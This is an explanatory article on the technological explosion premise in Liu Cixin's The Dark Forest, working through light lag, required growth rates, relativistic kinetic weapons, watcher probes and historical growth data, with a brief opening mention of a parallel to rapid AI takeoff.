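# The Technological Explosion Premise and Its Parallel to AI Takeoff

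## What is the technological explosion premise?

The technological explosion premise is the claim that any civilization, however primitive, may advance technologically so fast that it changes who can destroy whom before a distant observer can respond. It comes from *The Dark Forest*, a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, published in Chinese in 2008 and in Joel Martinsen's English translation in 2015. In the novel, the premise completes the dark forest argument about life in space. As *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) summarizes it, that argument concludes that a civilization that detects another should strike it at once. Some researchers make a similar claim about artificial intelligence, arguing that AI systems able to do AI research could improve so quickly that people and rival developers would have little time to react.

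### The argument around it

Liu starts from the Fermi paradox. The universe is 13.8 billion years old and has so many planets that intelligent life ought to have arisen many times, yet astronomers have detected none beyond Earth. *The Dark Forest* (Springer, 2016), a review of the novel, finds the same puzzle in Liu's opening pages. Michael Hart made the puzzle harder in 1975 by starting from the fact that no extraterrestrials are on Earth. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could have reached every star in the galaxy within two billion years. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) covers several possible explanations, including that few civilizations form, that they soon destroy themselves, and that they leave Earth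 alone like a nature reserve. Liu's answer is that the galaxy is full of civilizations that keep quiet out of fear.

In the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie meets Luo Ji, a former astronomer who now teaches sociology, at her daughter's grave. She suggests that he start a new subject, cosmic sociology, based on two axioms. The first is that survival is a civilization's primary need. The second is that civilization "continuously grows and expands" while the total matter in the universe stays constant. She adds that he will also need two concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either.

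The chain of suspicion is a regress. Suppose civilizations A and B have found each other. A cannot tell whether B means well. Even if B does, A cannot tell whether B believes that A means well, or whether B thinks that A thinks so. *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) describes this series as having no last step. People on Earth can often end such a regress by talking. Across interstellar distances, between species with nothing in common, talk is slow and hard to trust. A friendly message settles little because a hostile civilization would send the same one.

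In *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun rebuilt Liu's argument as a game and checked the formal steps with the proof assistant Lean. The two axioms alone do not imply Liu's conclusion. Civilizations that put survival first in a finite universe could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if some power enforced treaties, if defence reliably beat attack, or if they could deal with each other quickly and often. Liu needs further conditions to rule out each of these possibilities, and the chain of suspicion rules out only the first.

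Uncertainty about intentions does not by itself explain why a strong civilization would fear a weak one. If A has starships and B has the plough, A cannot read B's intentions but has no need to, since B cannot act on them. Only rough equals would then have reason to fear each other, and a strong civilization could ignore a weak one. Liu's best-known image allows no such exception. Fewston (2016), in *The Dark Forest*, quotes the passage from the English edition in which each civilization is an armed hunter in a forest who must fire on whatever he meets, even "a delicate infant or a tottering old man". Shooting the infant makes sense only if the infant may soon have a gun, which the technological explosion makes possible. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* describes the weaker civilization, as the stronger must see it, as a potential ticking time bomb.

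### Luo Ji's explanation

Late in the novel, Luo Ji gives the explanation that Ye Wenjie withheld to Shi Qiang, the policeman who has guarded him, using the two of them to represent two civilizations. He says that life on Earth is billions of years old and human civilization about five thousand, but modern technology developed in only about three hundred years, which is an explosion on the scale of the universe. He argues that every civilization has the potential for such an explosion, which something inside or outside it may trigger, and that there is no reason to think humans have advanced the fastest.

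He then argues that even a newborn civilization is a danger to a stronger one. Once the weaker one has learned that the stronger exists, the chain of suspicion applies to both. If the weaker one's technology then explodes, it may overtake the stronger within a few centuries, a very short time on a cosmic scale. Contact itself might trigger the explosion, because a message carries information, and merely knowing that another civilization exists may be enough.

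The list of shortening ages that readers often attach to this speech comes from *The Three-Body Problem*, the first book of the trilogy. In it, the Trisolarans, the aliens who plan to take Earth, review human history after their invasion fleet has set out. By their count, humans took more than a hundred thousand years to get from hunting and gathering to farming, a few thousand from farming to industry, two hundred from industry to the atomic age, and a few decades from there to the information age. This acceleration alarms them because the fleet will take about 400 years to arrive, and by then humans may be far more advanced than the fleet.

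Liu chose the milestones in this list, and a different set would give a different pace. The fixed sequence of ages also fits the reading in SF Encyclopedia's *Liu Cixin*, which takes the novel's cosmic sociology to be Marxist historical materialism applied to other planets. Still, the list shows the premise guiding a decision. The Trisolarans are the first civilization in the trilogy to act on fear of a technological leap, and they try to prevent it while their fleet is on the way by sending sophons, proton-sized computers that spoil physics experiments on Earth. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) calls this a strategy of technological strangulation.

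### Light lag

Luo Ji's remark about a few centuries matters because of distance. Nothing travels faster than light, so a watcher fifty light-years away learns of an alarming event at its target fifty years late, a delay called the light lag. A weapon sent at once at nearly the speed of light needs another fifty years to arrive, so the response comes at least a century after the event. Preparation adds to that time, and slower weapons add much more. Trisolaris is only about four light-years from Earth, so nearly all of its fleet's response time is travel.

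In Liu's novels, the Trisolarans avoid the light-speed delay because the sophons report to them instantly through quantum entanglement. Entanglement cannot carry messages in known physics, so a real observer would face the delay. Whether a civilization could make a technological leap before a response arrived depends on how far away the observer is and how fast the civilization's technology grows.

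*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) adds a case in which time dilation makes the problem worse for the observer. Time runs slowly aboard a vessel moving at almost the speed of light, so threats elsewhere seem to arise in moments. In one example, a year in the galaxy passes in less than an hour on board. At that rate, Luo Ji's three hundred years of modern technology would go by in under thirteen days.

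### One phrase, several claims

People who cite the premise do not always mean the same thing by it, and the differences decide how much evidence it needs.

The word "may" in the premise could mean that every target has some chance above zero of reaching the lethal threshold within the response time, or that this chance is substantial. The lethal threshold is the capability at which the target could destroy or gravely damage the watcher. Luo Ji asserts only the possibility, and the fiction itself counts against anything stronger. In *The Three-Body Problem*, the Trisolarans look back over some two hundred civilizations on their own planet and find none that accelerated as humans did.

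The weakest form of the technological explosion premise, that an explosion is merely possible, is very easy to satisfy. In Changkun's model, a civilization's capability is multiplied over a span of time τ by e^(gτ + ξ), where g is a steady growth rate and ξ is a random term. If ξ follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, the civilization has some chance of reaching any level, however weak it is at the start. (If ξ has an upper limit, a civilization that starts low enough cannot reach a given level in that time.) But suppose ξ follows a bell curve and typically raises or lowers capability about sevenfold, and a civilization watching another is safe unless the other exceeds its growth trend by a factor of a million. The chance of that is between two and three in a trillion, which is still enough to make the weakest form of the premise true.

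The same model shows why the size matters. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile now, and γ the probability that a target which is not hostile grows into a lethal threat before the watcher can check on it. The total threat is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). With p at 10%, a γ of a few in a trillion leaves the total at about 10%, while a γ of one half raises it to 55%. A very small γ might still matter if the stakes were high enough, but that depends on what an attack would risk. Changkun also notes that counting γ as a threat assumes that a civilization which becomes able to destroy another also becomes willing to, which the speed of technology does not imply.

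Another question is how far the target has to rise. Luo Ji describes the weaker party becoming the stronger one, and many retellings do the same. The Kardashev scale gives an idea of what overtaking would involve. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by the power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilization uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, roughly 10^16 to 10^17 watts for a planet like Earth. Type II uses the star's whole output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 0.73 on the scale by Carl Sagan's formula for intermediate values. To match a Type II observer, humans would have to multiply their energy use about twenty trillion times.

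A target civilization could be dangerous without catching up to the watcher. A thousand-tonne spacecraft moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10^22 joules, or roughly twenty-two years of humanity's present energy use. A Type I civilization uses that much in somewhere between a day and a few weeks. Building and aiming such a craft would be a separate problem, but a civilization has enough energy to wreck a planet's surface long before it reaches Type II. In the novel, Luo Ji holds off the Trisolarans, whose technology is far beyond Earth's, by threatening to broadcast their position to whoever else is listening, which requires no technological leap. Dam allows for this by counting a warning that brings down someone else's strike as a weapon. So the claim that a target may reach the lethal threshold is much easier to defend than the claim that it may overtake the watcher, and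 it is the one a frightened watcher would care about.

The scale is also a poor guide to danger because it measures energy use, which a watcher might see. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, argues that space is quite transparent and that telescopes could one day detect big structures or machines that give off a lot of energy. A small civilization with one good weapon would not stand out in that way.

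"However primitive" is the part of the premise most open to interpretation. Taken literally, it covers a Stone Age people, and the hunter's infant suggests that Liu intends this. Whitman Cobb reconstructs the reasoning more narrowly: if two civilizations can communicate, each already has technology on a scale that can threaten the other. On that reading, the premise covers societies with radio or something like it and excludes the ploughmen. The difference matters because, by the Trisolarans' own list of ages, humans took more than a hundred thousand years to get from hunting to farming but only a few decades to get from the atomic age to the information age. On the human record, then, a watcher who finds foragers has a very long time to think. The literal version needs a civilization that skips most of those stages, or a watcher too far away for even a hundred thousand years to be enough.

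Readers also differ about what triggers a technological explosion. Whitman Cobb defines one as significant technological change in the face of an immediate threat, while Luo Ji's account also allows internal causes. If only threats could set off an explosion, a watcher could safely leave a primitive neighbour alone by staying silent, because the neighbour would never learn that it had anything to fear. If explosions can also happen without a threat, as the human one presumably did, the neighbour could become dangerous even if the watcher stayed silent.

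### Earlier fiction

Liu was not the first to imagine a galaxy where being noticed is dangerous. *Where to Search For Life* (2026) traces the comparison with a defenceless person lost among predators to Leinster in 1945, Renmore in 1976 and Greg Bear in 1987. Murray Leinster's story "First Contact" is almost entirely about a chain of suspicion. A human and an alien ship meet in deep space, and neither crew dares to go home for fear that the other will follow. The two ships are nearly equal, though, and no one worries about a sudden technological leap.

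In other fiction, machines do the killing. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) names novels about destroyer probes by Fred Saberhagen, Gregory Benford and Alastair Reynolds. Saberhagen's berserkers were built to attack all life, regardless of its prospects. Reynolds's machines are closer to the premise because they cull species that have begun travelling between stars. *The Killing Star* (1995), by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, may be the closest, but its aliens bombard Earth only after humans have learned to fly at close to the speed of light. Arthur C. Clarke's "Rescue Party" (1946) treats the technological leap as a joke, without a massacre. Its alien visitors are astonished to find that a species with only two centuries of radio has built a fleet and left its dying planet.

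Liu adds a general rule that killing is the rational course for everyone in his universe. Smith contrasts this with David Brin and other writers of that generation, whose aliens hide because there may be a few killers out there. *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), a paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, kept the hiding but proposed a milder rule, concealment against unknown risks. Liu's own earlier story "The Village Teacher", which Zhang contrasts with the trilogy, is also milder. In it, an advanced civilization is about to wipe out Earth but first tests the knowledge of a few people there. It spares the planet because the pupils of a dying schoolteacher have learned Newton's laws by heart.

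## How fast would a civilization have to grow?

How fast a civilization has to grow to be dangerous depends on how long the civilization watching it takes to respond, and across interstellar distances most of that time is travel.

### The response time

For a target d light-years away, the light lag is d/c years, where c is the speed of light (one light-year per year). The watcher then spends some time L deciding and preparing, and its weapon, moving at speed v, takes another d/v years to arrive. The response time R is the sum:

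R = d/c + L + d/v

If the watcher has a weapon ready, L is zero and the response time depends only on the distance and the weapon's speed. A weapon moving at almost the speed of light gives a response time of about two years for every light-year of distance. At half the speed of light, the response time is three years per light-year, at a tenth it is eleven, and at a hundredth it is 101. No weapon can respond in less than two years per light-year, which is also the shortest time in which two civilizations can exchange a question and an answer. Changkun makes this minimum delay one of the conditions that Liu's conclusion needs.

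Nearly doubling a weapon's speed, from half of c to almost c, cuts the watcher's response time R by only a third. Speeds close to c are also the hardest to reach, because the weapon collides with interstellar dust and with photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, argue that these collisions set a practical speed limit. That limit matters little here, since a weapon at 0.9c already has a response time within 6% of the minimum.

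How long an attack takes to arrive depends on how far apart civilizations are. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, imagined a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy, an assumption he calls highly optimistic. They would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. With 100,000 civilizations, the spacing is about 430 light-years and the delay almost 900 years. Korhonen points out that the target could develop enough in those centuries to outclass the attacking force.

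A nearby civilization can also have a long response time. The Trisolaran fleet is so slow that the Trisolarans have roughly the same response time as a civilization 200 light-years away whose weapons travel at nearly the speed of light.

### When the watcher can wait

Now suppose the target starts to grow dangerously and the watcher can see the first sign of this. Let W be the warning time, from that sign until the target reaches the lethal threshold. If the watcher responds as soon as it sees the sign, its response arrives R years after the sign occurred. If W is greater than R, the response arrives in time, so the watcher can safely wait and look again rather than strike a target that shows no sign of danger. If W is less than R, a watcher that waits for a sign will respond too late.

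This assumes that the watcher looks constantly. If it looks only once every D years, the sign may appear just after it has looked, so W has to exceed R + D. For a civilization that plans in centuries, checking a suspicious neighbour every few years would take very little effort.

Suppose that every technological explosion takes three hundred years, Luo Ji's figure for modern technology, and that its beginning is visible from afar. A watcher with near-light-speed weapons can wait for the explosion to begin before attacking if the target is less than 150 light-years away. If the weapons travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is about 27 light-years. The Trisolarans could not have waited, because their response time was 400 years.

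Warning time depends on more than the speed of growth. Suppose the danger first becomes visible when the target's capability reaches some level Cs, and that capability then grows at a steady rate g until it reaches the lethal threshold C*. The warning time is

W = ln(C*/Cs) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A civilization that grows 5% a year and becomes conspicuous at a thousandth of the lethal threshold gives 138 years of warning. One that grows at only 1% a year, but looks harmless until it is halfway to the threshold, gives 69. The second grows five times more slowly and is twice as hard to deal with. So the technological explosion premise is really a claim about warning time. Fast growth is one way to make the warning short, and growth that nobody can see is another.

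### The growth rate the premise needs

Take the simplest case, in which the watcher sees a target with capability C0 and has to decide whether to act. Its response arrives R years after the moment it is looking at. For the target to be lethal by then, its capability must have risen from C0 to C* in R years, which takes an average growth rate of

g = ln(C*/C0) / R

This rate is an average, so the target could stagnate for most of the period, leap at the end, and still reach the threshold on time. The rate is also continuously compounded, which is almost the same as ordinary yearly growth for small values but not for large ones. For example, a rate of 153% multiplies capability by 4.6 every year.

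The table gives the required growth rate for three gaps between C0 and C*, assuming no preparation time. The largest gap, about 2 × 10^13, is between humanity's present power use and a Type II civilization's.

| Distance (light-years) | Weapon speed | Response time (years) | Gap of 10 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 2 × 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | near c | 20 | 11.5% | 35% | 153% |
| 50 | near c | 100 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 31% |
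| 100 | near c | 200 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1c | 1,100 | 0.21% | 0.63% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | near c | 2,000 | 0.12% | 0.35% | 1.5% |

The required growth rate is inversely proportional to the response time, so a target a hundred times farther away can grow a hundred times more slowly and still be lethal when the response arrives. The required rate rises only with the logarithm of the gap, so the largest gap, which is twenty billion times the middle one, requires a rate only 4.4 times as high.

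Because of that logarithm, including civilizations "however primitive" raises the required growth rate less than it seems to. If the watcher finds five million foragers who each use about 300 watts, counting food and firewood, their total power use is about 1/13,000 of humanity's today. To reach a thousand times humanity's present level, they would have to grow about 8% a year at 100 light-years, compared with 3.5% for a civilization starting at our level. At 1,000 light-years the rate is only 0.8%, though they would have to sustain it for two thousand years. At 10 light-years it is 82%, compounded continuously, so they would have to more than double their capability every year for twenty years, starting now.

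The time needed to build a weapon matters mainly for near neighbours. If a watcher 10 light-years away needs fifty years to build one, its response time rises from 20 years to 70, and the growth rate needed to open a thousandfold gap drops from 35% to about 10%. At 1,000 light-years, the same fifty years hardly matter. A nearby watcher can therefore make itself much safer by building the weapon in advance, without firing it.

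### What counts as lethal

The gaps of 10 and 1,000 are arbitrary until one knows how much capability it takes to destroy someone at interstellar range. The cheapest known method is probably to throw something heavy very fast. An object of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At everyday speeds γ is almost exactly 1 and the formula reduces to ½mv². At half the speed of light γ is about 1.155, so the object's kinetic energy is about 15% of the energy contained in its mass. *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a study of spacecraft pushed by lasers, uses the same formula and finds that a one-kilogram craft at 0.3c has kinetic energy equal to about a megaton of TNT, as much as a large thermonuclear weapon releases.

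Korhonen calculated the energy per tonne of spacecraft, and multiplying by a thousand gives the energy for a 1,000-tonne ship, which is a plausible size. The last column compares each energy with the world's energy supply in 2025, which was just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

| Speed of a 1,000-tonne craft | Energy (joules) | Energy (gigatons of TNT) | Years of world energy supply |
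|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 4.5 × 10^20 | 110 | 0.75 |
| 0.25c | 2.9 × 10^21 | 700 | 4.9 |
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3,300 | 23 |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^23 | 131,000 | 910 |

Korhonen cites an estimate of 6.5 gigatons for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Two tonnes moving at half the speed of light would match that. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a paper on defending Earth against asteroids, gives about 65,000 gigatons for a "planet killer" ten kilometres across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A thousand tonnes would carry a twentieth of the asteroid's energy at 0.5c and twice the asteroid's energy at 0.99c.

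An attack need not be that large to ruin a civilization. Asteroid researchers have estimated that an impact of around 500 gigatons would cause a global catastrophe, meaning it would kill more than a quarter of humanity, though the threshold could be ten times higher or lower. An object of about 150 tonnes moving at half the speed of light would carry 500 gigatons of energy. The comparison is rough because a small object at that speed would release much of its energy in the air, and nobody knows how its damage per joule would compare with an asteroid's.

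Suppose a civilization converts 30% of its launch energy into motion, which is generous, and spends that energy over ten years. To launch 150 tonnes at half the speed of light using a tenth of its energy supply, it would need about twelve times humanity's present power. To launch the full thousand tonnes using only 1% of its supply, it would need nearly 800 times humanity's present power. So in the table of growth rates, the gap of 10 roughly represents a society like ours that becomes able to wreck a planet with a great effort, and the gap of 1,000 represents one that could do far worse with a small share of its energy. The third gap is the growth needed to overtake a watcher that already commands the energy of its own star.

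All of this assumes that the watcher lives on one planet. A civilization spread over a hundred star systems would survive the loss of one, so its lethal threshold is much higher, and a target would have to grow more to reach it.

### Near neighbours and distant ones

Turning the formula around gives the distance at which a given growth rate becomes dangerous. With near-light weapons and no preparation it is

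d = ln(C*/C0) / 2g

in light-years. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold in the past 75 years, an average of 2.4% a year. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which projects the energy use of technological species, sets curves of 1%, 2% and 3% beside humanity's record since 1800, so 2.4% is an ordinary figure for an industrial society. At that rate a target closes a tenfold gap on a watcher 48 light-years away, a thousandfold gap on one 145 light-years away, and the gap to a star's output on one about 640 light-years away.

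A watcher 150 light-years from Earth therefore has reason to worry about us even if humanity only keeps growing as it has since the 1950s for another three centuries. That would count as a technological explosion, though not in the usual sense, because it would happen within the watcher's response time. For a watcher 10 light-years away, the same growth is slow and easy to follow, so whether a civilization is exploding depends partly on the watcher's distance.

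Growth would have to be much faster to surprise a near neighbour. At 10 light-years, a society like ours would have to double its capability every two years for twenty years to cross the thousandfold gap before a response could arrive. The neighbour could probably also see much of the activity such growth involves.

Distance also changes the odds in Changkun's model. With a thousandfold gap, a growth trend of 2% a year, and again a random term of about sevenfold, the chance that the target is above the lethal threshold when a response at near light speed arrives is about 0.06% at 10 light-years, 0.7% at 50, 7% at 100, 32% at 150 and 71% at 200. The example keeps the spread of the random term fixed at all distances, though a real spread would probably widen over longer periods.

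Most targets would be distant, because the number of stars within a given distance grows roughly with the cube of that distance (until the edge of the galaxy's disc). There are about a thousand times as many stars within 100 light-years as within 10. At Korhonen's optimistic spacing of 200 light-years, growth of 1.7% a year would open a thousandfold gap. The premise is therefore easy to satisfy, in theory, for the neighbours a civilization is most likely to have.

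For distant targets, the weak point is how long growth must last. The last row of the first table requires growth of only 1.5% a year, but for two thousand years without a collapse or a plateau. The physical ceilings on growth matter much more at 1,000 light-years than at 10.

### What energy leaves out

So far capability has meant power use, because it is easy to measure and because a kinetic weapon needs the energy. But power use is a poor measure of technology in general. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) calculates that the energy computers need for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950. A joule now powers about 500 billion times as many operations as it did then, an average improvement of 36% a year, while the energy supply grew by 2.4% a year. A watcher that measured only our power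 use would have seen a sixfold rise and missed almost all of the change.

Gurses proposes an index that includes both energy use and efficiency. It measures how many operations a civilization can perform per second, where an operation sets one bit of matter to a chosen value. The index adds an efficiency term B to the Kardashev number K, so a tenfold gain in efficiency counts as much as a tenfold gain in power. For computing, efficiency gains have raised humanity's index by 1.17 since 1950, while growth in energy use has raised it by about 0.08.

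There is no reason to think that the capability to destroy grows like computing. A thousand tonnes moving at half the speed of light carries the same energy whatever the design, and better computers can only reduce the energy wasted. If destructive capability did grow like computing, at 36% a year, a target 50 light-years away would close even the largest gap in the first table in less than a century.

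Other weapons might need very little energy. The physicist John Barrow proposed ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size down through genes and atoms to the structure of space and time. Humans already have gene technology, which comes early on that list. Korhonen mentions diseases, invasive species and harmful information as ways one civilization could unintentionally damage another. The lethal threshold for such threats might lie below humanity's present power use, in which case the gap in the formula is already closed.

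Judging a target by its energy can also make it look more dangerous than it is. Humanity could find the energy for the thousand-tonne projectile, but nobody knows how to build it. The obstacle is mostly engineering, and a distant observer has no good way to see how far that has progressed. Both C0 and C* in the growth formula are therefore uncertain. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in either one changes the required rate by only 1.2 percentage points at 100 light-years, but by 11.5 points at 10 light-years.

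There is no agreed alternative to the Kardashev scale. Gurses cites Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who wanted to abandon or heavily revise it. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers ranking civilizations by stored information, machine intelligence, or how far they have extended their lifespans. It concludes that the Kardashev levels are crude but have no obvious better replacement.

### A probe near the target

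A watcher could avoid much of the delay by keeping a probe near the target. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that an advanced civilization might send probes to other stars. *Looking for Lurkers* (2019) describes his proposal: robotic sentinels would stay near worlds with evolving species and track their progress, perhaps making contact once a species had developed radio or interplanetary flight. The probes could report home while they watched.

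A probe's usefulness depends on what it is allowed to do. One that only watches and reports does not shorten the response time, because its messages travel no faster than light. It does lengthen the warning time, because it can detect things that are not visible from another star. Suppose a distant telescope first detects danger when the target is at a tenth of the lethal threshold, and a local probe detects it at a thousandth. If the target grows at 2.4% a year, the probe raises the warning time from 96 years to 289. A watcher with near-light weapons could then be up to 145 light-years away, instead of 48, and still have time to respond after detecting danger.

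An armed probe that waits for orders eliminates the weapon's travel time, but its report must reach home and the order must come back. This takes 2d/c, the same as the response time with a near-light weapon launched from home. The probe greatly helps a watcher with slow weapons. At 100 light-years, it cuts the response time to 200 years, compared with 1,100 years for a weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light.

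Only a probe that can decide for itself removes the delay. If it waits ten times as far from the target as the Earth is from the Sun, news reaches it in under an hour and a half, and R shrinks to that travel time plus the time the probe needs to act. Even if acting takes a year, a target would have to multiply its capability a thousandfold within that year to overtake the probe. Against such a probe, the premise is false unless explosions are almost instantaneous.

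The objection is that the probe has to get there first. If the watcher sends it on first noticing the target, and it travels as fast as a weapon would, it arrives when the weapon would have. The probe still has the advantage, because it can look before it acts. A projectile could do both jobs. At half the speed of light and one light-month out, it is two months from impact and sees the target as it was a month ago. A sideways push of a little over a metre per second at that point would make it miss an Earth-sized planet. The watcher can therefore launch on suspicion and, if it trusts the machine's judgment, let the machine decide near the end whether to strike.

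An older civilization can avoid the problem by sending probes everywhere in advance. Korhonen argues that civilizations around a billion years old would have had time to put automated sentinels in most star systems. This would be easier if the probes could copy themselves. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that monitoring probes could replicate to spread quickly and hibernate to save energy and reduce wear. A one-kilogram probe at half the speed of light has a millionth of the energy of the thousand-tonne projectile. Any civilization that can fire such a projectile across interstellar space can therefore almost certainly send a small probe, though a probe that can stop at its destination is harder to build.

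The drawback is a loss of control, because a probe that acts alone for thousands of years applies rules its makers wrote before they knew anything about the target. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) counts it as an advantage that probes could keep working whether or not the civilization that launched them still exists, but this seems less of an advantage if the probe is armed. The target may also find the probe and learn that somebody is watching.

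### A watcher for whom everything happens at once

The travellers in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* move at a γ of about 10,000, so their clocks run slow by the same factor. This is a much worse problem for them than light lag. The paper, by the physicist Justin Feng and the independent researcher Chris Reiss, examines how quickly an enemy could appear.

Their evidence is that humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes into interstellar space in roughly 10,000 years. This is not fast for an ordinary watcher. By the response-time formula, a watcher with near-light weapons would have to be 5,000 light-years away for such a rise to fit within its response time. A watcher on a vessel heading towards Earth at γ = 10,000, though, would see all of that history in less than a year.

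Part of what goes wrong for such a crew is the preparation term. L counts the time that passes at the target, and the crew's deliberations run on a slow clock, so the formula becomes

R = d/c + γL + d/v

About 190 years pass outside if the crew takes a week to decide, and 10,000 if it takes a year. Even a nearby civilization could become very different in that time.

Their lethal threshold is also very low, because they supply the speed themselves. An enemy only needs to leave an object in their path. A 100-kilogram object at rest in the galaxy would hit a vessel at γ = 10,000 with about 10^23 joules, which is about the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. By this measure, humanity crossed the threshold in the 1970s when it launched the Voyager probes, which weigh 800 kilograms each and look nothing like weapons.

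The danger is smaller than those figures suggest. The enemy has to know where the vessel will be, and Reiss and Feng calculate that, on a journey of a light-year, the vessel's light arrives only 0.15 seconds before it does. The vessel can move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of galactic time, but that is enough to miss an obstacle if the crew varies its course unpredictably. A young civilization would have to guess the path of a ship it had never seen. The ships are also hypothetical. Pushing one of the size Reiss and Feng have in mind, about that of a kilometre-wide asteroid, takes a peak power some 500 million times humanity's present use.

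Reiss and Feng nevertheless think that the sudden appearance of enemies gives such travellers a strong reason to hide, and to carry "some autonomous measures to handle threats as they emerge". Machines that act without waiting for the crew would remove γL from the formula, just as an autonomous probe removes the light lag for a watcher at home.

Reiss and Feng also estimate how long a civilization would take to advance at an ordinary pace, measuring its capability mainly by its power use. If power use grew 1% a year, humanity would reach Type I in under a thousand years and Type II in about three thousand. A watcher with near-light-speed weapons would have to be about 1,500 light-years away for humanity to reach Type II within its response time. They doubt that even 1% is safe to assume, because if power use follows population, it may level off when the world's population peaks later this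 century.

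## Has humanity ever grown that fast?

Over the past two centuries, world output has grown about a hundredfold, the fastest sustained growth in human history. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) compiles estimates of gross world product (the value of everything people produce in a year) going back a million years. The table is calculated from these estimates, in 1990 dollars.

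| Period | World output at the end (billions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 78 | 0.04% | 1,800 |
| 1 to 1500 | 274 | 0.08% | 830 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 741 | 0.31% | 220 |
| 1820 to 1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 |
| 1913 to 1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950 to 2019 | 73,600 | 3.8% | 18 |

A target 100 light-years away would need to grow 3.5% a year for two hundred years to close a thousandfold gap. World economic output has grown slightly faster than that since 1950, but has not sustained that pace for two hundred years. Counting back from 2019, the last tenfold rise in output took about sixty years, the last hundredfold rise two hundred, and the last thousandfold rise about 2,100. Those periods match the response times of watchers with near-light-speed weapons roughly 30, 100 and 1,050 light-years away. Economic output is only a loose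 measure of destructive power, but it has never risen a thousandfold within a few centuries. It grew less than 200-fold in the three hundred years that Luo Ji calls an explosion.

### Ages that get shorter

Liu's list of ever-shorter ages resembles several that people have drawn up in earnest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a chart of milestones running from the formation of the Milky Way to the decoding of DNA, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov made his own list, from the origin of life to the information revolution. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted both lists into rates, in milestones per year, and found that both closely follow the curve

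rate = C / (t* − t)

where t is the date and t* the year in which the rate becomes infinite. Kurzweil's list gives C ≈ 2 and t* = 2029, and Panov's gives a t* of 2027. By the first formula, milestones came about once a millennium around the year 29 and once a century around 1829.

The fit is almost perfect, but the way people make such lists could produce it. If each milestone lies about half as long ago as the one before, the rate follows this curve with C = 2 and reaches infinity at about the time the list was made. People tend to list events this way because they know more about recent ones and think them more important. Korotayev takes the curves seriously but expects a long slowdown after the singular date, not an explosion. A better test of acceleration would use something that can be counted.

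### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, and according to their formula, the population would become infinite on the date in the title.

The formula comes from a small change to ordinary exponential growth. Let y be the size of the population and s a constant. If

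dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

then the growth rate is s·y^B. When B is zero the rate is constant, and the population grows exponentially. When B is above zero the rate rises with size, which is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is

y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. The reason is easiest to see when B = 1. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a thousand years, the next takes five hundred and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into two thousand years.

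Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why human numbers might behave like this. He combined two old ideas. One is that more people have more ideas, and an idea, unlike a field, can be used by everybody at once. The other is Thomas Malthus's: when technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Suppose output is A·p^α, where A is technology, p is population, and α is below one because land is limited. If income per person stays at a subsistence level m, then

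p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

and if technology grows at a rate k·p, in proportion to the number of people thinking, then population grows at the rate k·p/(1−α). This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. Kremer tested the prediction on estimates going back a million years and found that population growth had indeed been roughly proportional to population for most of history.

World population is a little over eight billion and is not approaching infinity. With B = 1, the formula requires a growth rate of 1/(t_c − t). For 1968 that is 1.7%, below the actual rate of 2.1%. But the growth rate peaked that year, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that it has since halved. By 2019 the formula required nearly 13%, while the actual rate was about 1%. Matching the formula to the 1950 population gives 25 billion people for 2019, more than three times the actual number.

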